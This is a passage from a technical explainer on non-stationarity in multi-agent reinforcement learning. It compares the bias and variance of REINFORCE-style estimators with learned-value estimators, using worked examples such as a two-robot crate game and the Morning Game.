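# Non-stationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the trade-off between REINFORCE-style and value-based estimators

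## What do agents learn, and from which estimates?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners into one environment, such as robots in a warehouse, players in a video game, or language models that divide up a task. Each agent's reward then depends on what the others do, and because the others are learning too, the conditions it faces keep changing, which is known as non-stationarity.

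To improve, an agent needs an estimate of how good its actions are. REINFORCE-style estimators, named after a 1992 algorithm, add up the rewards the agent receives after acting. They are correct on average but noisy. Value-based estimators instead use a learned prediction of those rewards. They are less noisy, but the prediction can be wrong, especially when several agents are learning, because it may reflect behaviour that the others have since abandoned. Most algorithms in use combine the two.

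### The game and its values

The standard model is the Markov game. It has $n$ agents, a set of states $s$, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the probability of the next state when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. A reward function $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$ gives agent $i$'s reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. If all agents receive the same reward, the game is cooperative. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues) studies this case under the name "identical-payoff games", and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) also covers it. Often an agent sees only part of the state and has to act on its own history of observations and actions. The formulas below use $s$, but they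 also apply with the history in its place.

In a small example game, two robots stand at a heavy crate, and at each step each robot either lifts or waits. If both lift, the crate goes up, the team earns 10 and the game ends. If only one lifts, the team loses 1 and the crate stays where it is. If both wait, nothing happens. The discount factor is 0.8.

A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in state $s$, and the joint policy is the product of the agents' policies. Suppose each robot lifts with probability one half.

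The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

If one robot lifts alone, then both wait, then both lift, the return is $-1 + 0 + 0.64 \times 10 = 5.4$.

The state value is the average return from a state under the joint policy, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. In the crate game, this value satisfies $V = \tfrac14 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12(-1 + 0.8V) + \tfrac14(0.8V)$, so $V = 5$.

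The action value fixes the first action as well: $Q^\pi(s, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, \mathbf{a}_t = \mathbf{a}]$. It is 10 if both robots lift, 3 if only one does, and 4 if both wait. A single robot that does not know its partner's choice faces an average of these numbers:

$$Q_i^\pi(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

$a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of all agents other than $i$. For the single robot, lifting is worth 6.5 and waiting 3.5, both averaged over the partner's coin flip.

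An action's advantage is its value minus the policy's average value, $A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$. For one robot, the advantage is +1.5 for lifting and −1.5 for waiting.

### Learning from sampled returns

Let agent $i$'s policy have adjustable parameters $\theta_i$, such as the weights of a neural network, and let $J$ be the expected return from the start of the game. Policy-gradient methods move $\theta_i$ in the direction in which $J$ rises. An episode $\tau$ has probability $\Pr(\tau)$ and return $G(\tau)$, so $J$ is the sum of $\Pr(\tau)\, G(\tau)$ over all possible episodes. Since $\nabla \Pr = \Pr \cdot \nabla \log \Pr$, the gradient becomes an average that an agent can sample:

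$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \sum_\tau G(\tau)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \Pr(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\, G(\tau)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \Pr(\tau) \,\big]$$

The probability of an episode is a long product, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

$$\log \Pr(\tau) = \log \rho(s_0) + \sum_t \Big[ \log T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) + \sum_j \log \pi_j(a_{j,t} \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Only the terms with $j = i$ contain $\theta_i$, and everything else drops out of the derivative. An action also cannot affect rewards that came before it, which leaves the REINFORCE estimator:

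$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t G_t\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t) \Big]$$

REINFORCE multiplies the return by the gradient of the agent's own log-probabilities, so the agent does not have to know the transition function or the other agents' policies. Both still affect which episodes occur and what returns they yield, but the agent can compute the estimate by playing and recording its own actions and rewards.

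*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE. It was in a sense a multi-agent method from the start, because Williams treated each unit of a neural network as a separate learning agent and broadcast a single reward to all of them. Peshkin and colleagues later proved that in cooperative games, if every agent runs REINFORCE on its own policy, the updates are the same at each step as those of a single learner adjusting all the policies together. No agent needs to see another's actions, but all must update at the same time.

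In the crate game, let the robot's one parameter be the log-odds of lifting. At even odds, $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 after a lift and −0.5 after a wait. The true gradient at the first decision is then $\tfrac12(0.5 \times 6.5) - \tfrac12(0.5 \times 3.5) = 0.75$, so the robot should lift more often. Estimates from single episodes can be far from this value. If both agents lift at once, the estimate is +5. If both wait and then both lift, the return is 8 and the estimate is −4, so the update makes waiting more likely.

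Much of that scatter comes from the fact that most returns are positive, so that almost anything the robot tries gets reinforced. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from the return. It leaves the average unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a_i}\big[ b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \big] = b(s) \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, \frac{\nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_i \mid s)}$$
$$= b(s)\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

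The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the agent's own action, a condition Williams already imposed. The usual choice for $b$ is an estimate of the state value.

### Learning from predictions

Q-learning has no explicit policy. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s, a)$ for every state and action, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another in order to explore. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, it makes the correction

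$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose a robot holds the estimates 6.5 for lifting and 3.5 for waiting, and lifts alone. The target is $-1 + 0.8 \times 6.5 = 4.2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for lifting falls from 6.5 to 6.27.

The target itself contains an estimate, because the agent uses its prediction for the next state in place of all the rewards still to come. This is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the game to end, and it keeps randomness in the rest of the episode out of the update. However, an error in one prediction spreads to the predictions computed from it. For a single agent in a fully observable environment, Q-learning still converges to the optimal values, given enough exploration and a shrinking learning rate.

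Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions another policy chose. A record of a state, an action, the reward and the next state stays valid when the agent's own policy changes. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network, rely on this when they train from a replay buffer. As Amato describes the method, the agent stores its past steps, trains on random samples of them, and computes the targets with an older copy of the network to keep learning stable. REINFORCE is on-policy. Its formula averages over episodes from the current policies, so it needs new episodes after each update.

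All of this assumes that the environment is stationary. Williams made that assumption "tacitly", and it fails once the other agents in the environment are learning.

### Between the two

Actor-critic methods keep both a policy, the actor, and a learned value function, the critic. In the simplest version the actor follows the REINFORCE formula with the return replaced by the temporal-difference error:

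$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If $V$ is correct, $\delta_t$ equals the advantage on average. In the crate game with $V = 5$, lifting gives $\delta_t = +5$ when the partner also lifts and $-2$ when it does not, which averages to the +1.5 found above.

Two kinds of error matter in comparing such estimators: bias, the distance between an estimator's average and the true gradient, and variance, the spread of single estimates around that average. More data reduces the effect of variance but not bias. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) considered bias the worse problem because, however much data is used, it can make an algorithm settle on a policy that is not even locally optimal.

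Variance alone is a poor measure of how well an agent can learn, because the same noise does more harm where the gradient is small. That was the argument of Roberts and Tedrake, in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, who compared the part of an update that lies along the true gradient with the part perpendicular to it. A simpler signal-to-noise ratio divides the size of the true gradient by the standard deviation of its estimate. For one robot's first decision at the crate, the figures are:

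| What multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled return | 0.75 | 3.13 | 0.24 |
| Sampled return minus a baseline of 5 | 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.40 |
| Temporal-difference error, critic predicts 5 (correct) | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| Temporal-difference error, critic predicts 8 (wrong) | 0.45 | 1.03 | 0.73 |

With plain returns, the robot has to average about 17 episodes before the noise is as small as the gradient. The baseline cuts that to about 6, and a correct critic cuts it to about 3. The critic that predicts 8 gives the best signal-to-noise ratio, but its gradient estimates average 40 per cent too low, so a good ratio is not evidence that an estimator is unbiased.

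The ratio also changes during training. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) computed its inverse square, the variance over the squared gradient, exactly for some simple single-agent control systems. This quantity typically grew as the policy neared its optimum. One cause is that the best policies in these systems have almost no randomness. If a policy adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its actions, the typical size of $\nabla \log \pi$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so it grows as the policy becomes less random.

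An algorithm does not have to choose between full returns and one-step predictions. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, adds up the temporal-difference errors of all later steps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma \lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only $\delta_t$ remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the sampled return minus the baseline $V(s_t)$, which is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is. With the wrong critic from the table, raising $\lambda$ moves the average estimate from 0.45 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.68 at $\lambda = 0.9$ and the correct 0.75 at $\lambda = 1$, but generally adds noise. In tests on balancing a pole and on simulated walking robots, settings between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best, and $\lambda = 0$ did poorly because of its bias. These were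 single-agent tasks, where a critic becomes outdated only through the agent's own learning.

Plain REINFORCE updates the policy once per batch of episodes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), makes several passes over the same batch and weights actions by their estimated advantage, calculated with a method such as generalized advantage estimation (GAE). To keep the policy close to the one that produced the data, PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, for instance at 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the ratio past these limits doesn't improve the training objective.

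### Who sees what during training

Any of these estimators can use more or less information about the other agents. Amato classifies methods by how much of this information is available during training and afterwards.

Independent learners learn only from their own observations, actions and rewards. Each runs a single-agent algorithm as if the others were part of the environment. Independent Q-learning and the REINFORCE scheme of Peshkin and colleagues work this way. Agents that must learn during deployment, without a shared training phase, can only learn this way.

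At the other extreme, a central controller treats the team as one agent that picks a joint action from everyone's observations. This removes the problem of other learners, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so four agents with five actions each have 625. The agents must also communicate constantly after training. However, the controller can coordinate actions in ways that separate policies cannot. Peshkin and colleagues give the example of a diet that ideally consists of vodka with pickles 10 per cent of the time and milk with cereal otherwise. If one controller picks the drink and another the food, each with the right frequencies but without coordination, 18 per cent of meals are mismatched.

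Centralized training with decentralized execution is the most common arrangement. Agents train in a simulator where the algorithm has access to everything, then each acts only on its own information. Actor-critic methods suit this arrangement because the critic is used only to train the actor. A joint critic, known in the literature as a centralized critic, can therefore take in all agents' observations and actions, while each actor sees only its own. The boundaries of the arrangement are unclear, and Amato knows of no formal definition. For example, many supposedly independent learners share one neural network during training, which Amato considers enough to make them centralized.

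## Why does the problem change when other agents learn?

### The environment as one agent meets it

Like the value of its actions, the reward that agent $i$ can expect for an action is an average over what the others may do:

$$r_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The same averaging gives the agent's transition probabilities:

$$T_i^{\pi_{-i}}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

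Together these make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the one-agent version of a Markov game. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) calls it the agent's induced MDP. The game's own functions $r_i$ and $T$ never change, but $\pi_{-i}$ appears in both formulas, so the agent's rewards and transitions change when the others update their policies.

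In the crate game, if the partner lifts half the time, lifting earns 4.5 on average in that step and ends the game with probability 0.5. If the partner learns to lift only one time in ten, lifting earns 0.1 on average and ends the game with probability 0.1. The expected return for a robot that always lifts drops from 7.5 to 0.36, even though its own behavior hasn't changed.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, define non-stationarity in this way. If $k$ counts the learning updates, agent $i$'s expected return can change while the game and its own policy stay the same:

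$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k}) \neq J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^{k+1})$$

### Randomness and self-caused change

If all the other agents keep to fixed policies, agent $i$ faces an ordinary MDP that depends on those policies, as *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) sets out. The environment is then stationary even if the other agents act at random. With a partner that flips a fair coin forever, the reward for lifting the crate varies, but its average stays at 4.5 and more data brings the estimate closer to it. Single-agent algorithms are good enough for this case, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017).

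A partner can even react to the agent without causing non-stationarity. In a repeated game, the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its behaviour varies but follows a fixed rule, so an agent that includes the previous round in its state faces an MDP again. In principle this works for learners too. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe a learning algorithm as a fixed function that turns past observations into a policy, so the rules would stay constant if the state contained the entire history. But no such state would occur twice, so the agent could not average over repeated visits. In practice the agent leaves most of the past out of its state, and the partner's learning then looks like a change in the rules.

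The agent's own learning also changes the values it is trying to estimate, even when there are no other agents. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways this happens. A better policy reaches new states, so the training data change. The true value function changes, because it describes the current policy. With bootstrapping, the targets keep changing even under a fixed policy, because the estimates in them improve.

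The crate game shows the second of these effects. If the partner keeps choosing by coin flip while the robot goes from lifting half the time to always lifting, the state value rises from 5 to 7.5. But the induced MDP stays the same, so the optimal action values that Q-learning is trying to learn also stay the same, at 7.5 for lifting and 5.5 for waiting. If the partner's lifting rate falls to one in ten, those optimal values fall to 0.36 for lifting and 0.19 for waiting.

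The change an agent causes by its own learning usually fades as its policy settles, but it can still do damage. Igl and colleagues trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes over its data and corrupted the data in the first 1,000, for example with wrong labels that they gradually corrected. Final accuracy was almost unaffected on the training images but clearly worse on new images, despite the 1,500 clean passes that followed. This experiment used supervised learning, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. But the team also found that agents generalised better in several video-game-like tasks when their policy was periodically copied into a fresh network.

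### The Morning Game

A smaller game makes the effect of a partner's learning easier to calculate. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses the Morning Game, which is based on the diet example of Peshkin and colleagues. Two agents make breakfast together. One picks cereal or pickles, the other picks milk or vodka, and both receive the same reward. The reward is 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other two combinations. The game ends after each agent chooses once, so a partner's learning can change only the rewards an agent receives, not the transitions.

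Let $p$ be the probability that the partner picks milk. Cereal is then worth $3p$ and pickles $1-p$:

| Partner picks milk with probability | Cereal | Pickles | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Pickles |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Either |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Cereal |

As $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the value of cereal increases fivefold and the best choice changes from pickles to cereal. An agent that learned its values at $p = 0.1$ and has not updated them will keep eating pickles. Lyu and colleagues describe such a value function as "partially obsolete" and biased towards the returns of earlier policies.

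Near the flip at $p = 0.25$, an agent will struggle to tell a change in $p$ from sampling noise. Suppose it wants to know whether $p$ is 0.2 or 0.3. The standard error of the observed milk frequency falls to 0.05, half the gap between these values, only after about 75 breakfasts. If the partner is learning, $p$ may well have changed again by then.

### How far can values move?

The shift in value is limited by how much the partner's policy changes. The usual measure is the total-variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities:

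$$D = \tfrac12 \sum_{a_{-i}} \big| \pi'_{-i}(a_{-i}) - \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}) \big|$$

When a policy changes, some actions gain probability and others lose it, and both the total gain and the total loss equal $D$. In the worst case, all of this probability moves from the partner action that pays agent $i$ least to the one that pays it most. In a one-step game this gives

$$\big| Q'_i(a_i) - Q_i(a_i) \big| \le D \cdot \Big( \max_{a_{-i}} r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - \min_{a_{-i}} r_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \Big)$$

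In the Morning Game, changing $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 gives $D = 0.4$. Rewards for cereal range from 0 to 3, so its value can shift by at most $3 \times 0.4 = 1.2$, and it shifts by exactly that much, from 0.3 to 1.5. Small changes add up when there are many partners. If ten agents each change their policy by only 0.04, their joint policy can change by up to a third.

Longer games are worse for two reasons. The changed policy acts at every step, and each changed action can lead to different states later on. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, consider a group of agents that change their policies while everyone else keeps theirs. Let $J$ be the summed expected return of the agents outside the group, $R$ the largest absolute value of their summed reward in one step, and $D_{\max}$ the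 largest total-variation change in the group's joint policy at any observation. With $\gamma < 1$, a step in their proof gives

$$\big| J' - J \big| \le \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D_{\max}$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the number of steps at which the group acts differently, and the other comes from the number of later steps that each action can affect. At $\gamma = 0.99$, their product is 10,000.

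Duan and colleagues' final theorem measures change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of $D_{\max}$, but it leaves out a square root and so fails for small changes. If $p$ goes from 0.50 to 0.51 in the Morning Game, an agent that always eats cereal gains 0.03, but the theorem as printed limits the gain to less than 0.001. The $D_{\max}$ version above is correct but can be very loose. When the crate partner's lifting rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the always-lifting robot's return changes by 7.1, while the bound is 200.

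*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) gives a similar bound that separates changes in rewards from changes in transitions. In tasks that last $H$ steps, the optimal action values differ between two episodes by at most the summed change in rewards plus $H$ times the summed change in transition probabilities. The transition term is multiplied by $H$ because a different transition can affect the reward at every later step.

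### Learners that chase each other

These bounds hold whatever causes the others' policies to change. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes non-stationarity caused by changes in the environment itself from non-stationarity caused by other agents' learning. For example, a robot and a learning partner adapt to each other's policies, whereas wear in the robot's motor changes the environment without adapting to the robot's policy.

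*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, in which each player's improvement makes the other's policy outdated. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, which teaches the first to play rock, and so on.

To see what this does to gradient learners, it helps to remove the noise. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, studied two players with two actions each who know the exact gradient of their expected payoff and follow it in very small steps. Their equations cover matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the probabilities that the first and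 second player show heads. The two gradients are

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = 4\beta - 2, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = 2 - 4\alpha$$

Both are zero only at $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac12$. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Anywhere else, the players circle around it. To check this, write $x = \alpha - \tfrac12$ and $y = \beta - \tfrac12$, so that $dx/dt = 4y$ and $dy/dt = -4x$. The squared distance from the equilibrium then stays constant:

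$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = 2x \cdot 4y + 2y \cdot (-4x) = 0$$

Suppose the first player starts by playing heads 75 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. The second player moves towards tails to avoid matches and reaches 25 per cent heads, by which time the first has followed it down to 50 per cent. As the first player continues to 25 per cent, the second turns back towards heads. The first follows again, and both return to where they started. With steps of a fixed size, the players instead spiral away from the equilibrium. At a step size of 0.05, their distance from it grows by about 2 per cent per update until one of them reaches 0 or 100 per cent heads.

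Singh and colleagues proved that in every two-player, two-action game, if the policies do not converge to a Nash equilibrium, the average payoffs still converge to those of one. In matching pennies, for example, both players' average payoffs converge to zero. The result also holds for finite step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate.

Cycles of this kind cannot occur if the two players share the same payoffs, but learning can still settle on the worse outcome. In the Morning Game, where $c$ is the probability of cereal and $p$ the probability of milk, the gradients are $4p - 1$ for $c$ and $4c - 1$ for $p$. If both probabilities start above 1/4, the agents push each other towards cereal and milk. If both start below 1/4, the agents end up with pickles and vodka. The payoff is then 1 instead of 3, and neither agent can improve on this alone.

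The gradients in matching pennies are exact, so a less noisy or less biased estimator would not stop the circling. But outdated estimates can make the problem worse. The first player's advantage of heads over tails is $4\beta - 2$, which has the opposite sign half a cycle later. If the player's value estimates lag by half a cycle, every update goes in the wrong direction.

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) examines larger games, in which several players steer one system. The state is a list of numbers that responds linearly to the players' inputs, each player's cost is quadratic in the state and its own input, and each policy is a matrix that turns the state into an input. With a single player, policy gradient is guaranteed to find the optimum. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain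 is the other's loss, it converges if it starts close enough to a Nash equilibrium. The paper shows that even this weaker guarantee fails when the players' interests are neither identical nor opposed.

In their games, the gradients of all players vanish together only at Nash equilibria, so the learners can settle only there. But some equilibria are saddle points, which attract the learners from some directions and repel them in others. Players who start at random points near such an equilibrium will almost surely fail to converge to it. To estimate how common this is, the team drew 1,000 random two-player systems with a two-dimensional state for each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent of the games had an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids. These percentages depend on how the team drew the games, so they do not show how often the problem arises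 in applications.

The team then ran policy gradient on two of these games, again with exact gradients, starting close to the equilibrium. In both, the players moved away from it and settled into a cycle. Unlike in matching pennies, neither the average policies nor the average payoffs matched the equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues say the findings extend to unbiased gradient estimates and to actor-critic methods, because all of them are meant to follow the same underlying dynamics.

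Some algorithms can do better than plain gradient ascent, but there seem to be limits. Yorulmaz and colleagues studied agents that never see each other's policies, rewards or values. They also relaxed the goal to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mixture of joint policies from which no agent would gain by committing to a policy of its own in advance. Assuming a conjecture from complexity theory, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can bring such agents to an accurate equilibrium in every discounted game. Their own algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

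### Five ways to respond

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sorted several dozen algorithms by how they deal with changes in the other agents. The five categories are ignore, forget, respond to target models, learn models, and theory of mind. Later categories make more sophisticated assumptions but don't necessarily perform better.

The simplest response is to treat the environment as stationary. Independent Q-learning and fictitious play both do this. Fictitious play counts the partner's past actions and picks the best reply to their frequencies. Suppose a fictitious player has had 100 breakfasts with a partner that chose milk 10 times, and the partner then switches to $p = 0.5$. The old data keep the estimated frequency below 1/4 for about another 60 breakfasts. During that time the player eats pickles and earns 1 less per breakfast, on average, than it would with cereal.

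Algorithms that forget give more weight to recent data. If the player uses only the last 20 breakfasts, it will typically notice the switch after about 8. But with so few data points, the estimated frequency has a standard error between 0.07 and 0.11, so the player will sometimes change its mind for no reason. REINFORCE fits this category well because it discards each batch of episodes after one update. Other algorithms, such as WoLF-PHC, adjust how fast they learn. WoLF-PHC was designed to converge when all players use it, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that it loses its guarantees against other kinds of opponents.

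An algorithm can also prepare for a particular type of opponent. Minimax-Q assumes that the opponent wants to minimise the agent's reward. In the Morning Game, a minimax agent would choose cereal a quarter of the time, which guarantees it an average of 0.75 whatever the partner does. It would earn the same average with a partner that always brings milk, although it could have earned 3. Other algorithms in this category assume that the opponent switches among a known set of strategies, and they do badly if the opponent uses a strategy outside that set.

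If the agent has no such list, it can learn models of the others from their behaviour. Algorithms that do this usually assume that an opponent keeps to one strategy for a while and then switches to another. The agent learns a new model when it detects a switch, and may keep the old one in case the opponent returns to its earlier strategy. This works less well when the opponent changes a little after every round, as a gradient learner does, or reasons about the agent in turn.

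Theory of mind covers that last possibility. The agent assumes that the others are modelling it, predicts how they would respond to what they expect it to do, and chooses its best response. It can repeat this reasoning to any depth, but it needs a starting assumption about how the simplest players behave, and the amount of computation grows quickly. In the Morning Game, such an agent might eat cereal even at $p = 0.1$, giving up 0.6 per breakfast at first because it expects its partner to learn to bring milk.

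## How noisy is REINFORCE, and what does a learned value trade for that noise?

The Morning Game is small enough that we can compute exactly how noisy REINFORCE is and how biased a learned value becomes when the partner's learning makes it outdated.

### Five estimates of one gradient

Let agent 1's only parameter be its log-odds of choosing cereal, and suppose that both agents currently choose evenly. As in the crate game, $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 after one action (cereal) and −0.5 after the other (pickles). With a partner that brings milk half the time, cereal is worth 1.5 and pickles 0.5, so the true gradient is

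$$\tfrac12 (0.5 \times 1.5) - \tfrac12 (0.5 \times 0.5) = 0.25$$

and the agent should eat cereal more often.

REINFORCE estimates this number from one breakfast at a time. Cereal with milk returns 3 and gives an estimate of +1.5, pickles with vodka returns 1 and gives −0.5, and the two mismatched breakfasts return 0 and give an estimate of 0. All four are equally likely, so the mean estimate is the correct 0.25. But the variance is 0.5625, and one breakfast in four pushes the agent towards pickles.

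The table compares this with four alternatives. A local advantage comes from a local critic, which receives only agent 1's action and averages over the partner's.

| What multiplies $\nabla \log \pi$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled return | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Sampled return minus a baseline of 1 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Sampled return minus an outdated baseline of 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.3525 |
| Exact local advantage | 0.25 | 0 |
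| Local advantage learned when $p$ was 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |

The exact local advantage is +0.5 for cereal and −0.5 for pickles, so both actions give a gradient estimate of 0.25. The variance of 0.3125 that remains with the best constant baseline therefore comes entirely from the partner's coin flip, which the local critic averages out.

The last row also has no noise, but it has the wrong sign. With the old values of 0.3 for cereal and 0.9 for pickles, the agent computes −0.15 at every breakfast. More breakfasts won't correct the sign unless the agent also updates the values.

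### An outdated baseline and an outdated value

The outdated baseline of 0.6 comes from the same old values: it is what an agent that chooses evenly used to earn on average. Subtracting it from a fresh return does very little harm. For any constant baseline $b$ in this game,

$$\text{variance} = 0.3125 + 0.25\,(b - 1)^2$$

and the mean stays at 0.25. Any baseline between 0 and 2 is better than none.

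Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove the general version of the formula above in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*. An error in the baseline increases the variance by the square of the error times the average squared length of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is 0.25 in the Morning Game. The paper studies teams of language models, but the proof covers any agents with differentiable stochastic policies.

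An outdated baseline adds noise, while an outdated value used in place of the return adds bias. In longer games, the temporal-difference error can do both, because it uses the critic for the current state and again for the next one. An error in $V(s_t)$ is a baseline error and only adds noise, but an error in $V(s_{t+1})$ can bias the gradient because it changes the estimate of all the rewards still to come. That is why the critic that predicted 8 at the crate made the average estimate 40 per cent too low.

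None of this makes learned values a bad choice. If agent 1 chooses evenly, the true gradient in the Morning Game is simply $p - 0.25$, and a value learned at an earlier milk probability $p_{\text{old}}$ gives $p_{\text{old}} - 0.25$. The bias is exactly the amount by which the partner has changed. Averaging plain returns over $M$ breakfasts leaves a variance of $0.5625/M$, so REINFORCE has the smaller mean squared error once

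$$M > \frac{0.5625}{(p - p_{\text{old}})^2}$$

When a partner changes slowly, REINFORCE needs many breakfasts to beat an old value. It needs only four if the partner has moved from 0.1 to 0.5, but 57 if it has moved from 0.4 to 0.5, and more than 5,600 if it has moved by only 0.01.

The zero variance in the table is also somewhat optimistic, because it takes the critic as given, when the critic has to learn from the same noisy breakfasts. Suppose the critic moves each value a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards every new return for that dish. After the partner's jump from 0.1 to 0.5, a critic with $\alpha = 0.1$ ranks cereal above pickles, on average, once the agent has tried each dish five times. With $\alpha = 0.01$ this takes 47 tries of each. But the faster critic's values keep fluctuating, and these random errors give the gradient estimate a standard deviation of about 0.09, compared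 with 0.03 for the slower critic.

Both figures are far below the 0.75 of a single raw return, though the comparison slightly favours the critic. This is because errors in separate returns are independent and average out over successive updates, while a critic's error stays in every update until the critic changes. Lyu and colleagues saw this when they trained agents on the Morning Game 200 times. With local critics, the gradient for a given action did not vary from episode to episode, but the critics in different runs had different errors.

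### Larger batches

REINFORCE can reduce its noise without a critic by averaging more episodes per update, since averaging $M$ independent episodes divides the variance by $M$. In the Morning Game with plain returns, the standard deviation of the gradient estimate equals the gradient when each update averages 9 breakfasts, and half the gradient when it averages 36.

This works as intended only if the other agents' policies stay fixed while the batch is collected. A shared training program can ensure that by having all agents act with fixed policies and then update at the same time, as in the scheme of Peshkin and colleagues. When agents learn independently, each on its own schedule, the other agents' policies may change partway through a batch.

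Suppose the partner keeps learning, and its milk probability rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.5 over 400 breakfasts. If agent 1 averages all 400, its estimate has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, but its expected value is 0.05, which is the gradient midway through the batch and a fifth of the current one. If it averages only the last 100, the standard deviation rises to about 0.07, but the expected estimate is 0.20, so the typical total error is less than half as large.

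A batch average lags behind a steady drift by half the change that takes place during the batch. If the gradient drifts by $d$ per episode and a single estimate has variance $v$, the expected squared error is about

$$\frac{v}{M} + \Big(\frac{dM}{2}\Big)^2$$

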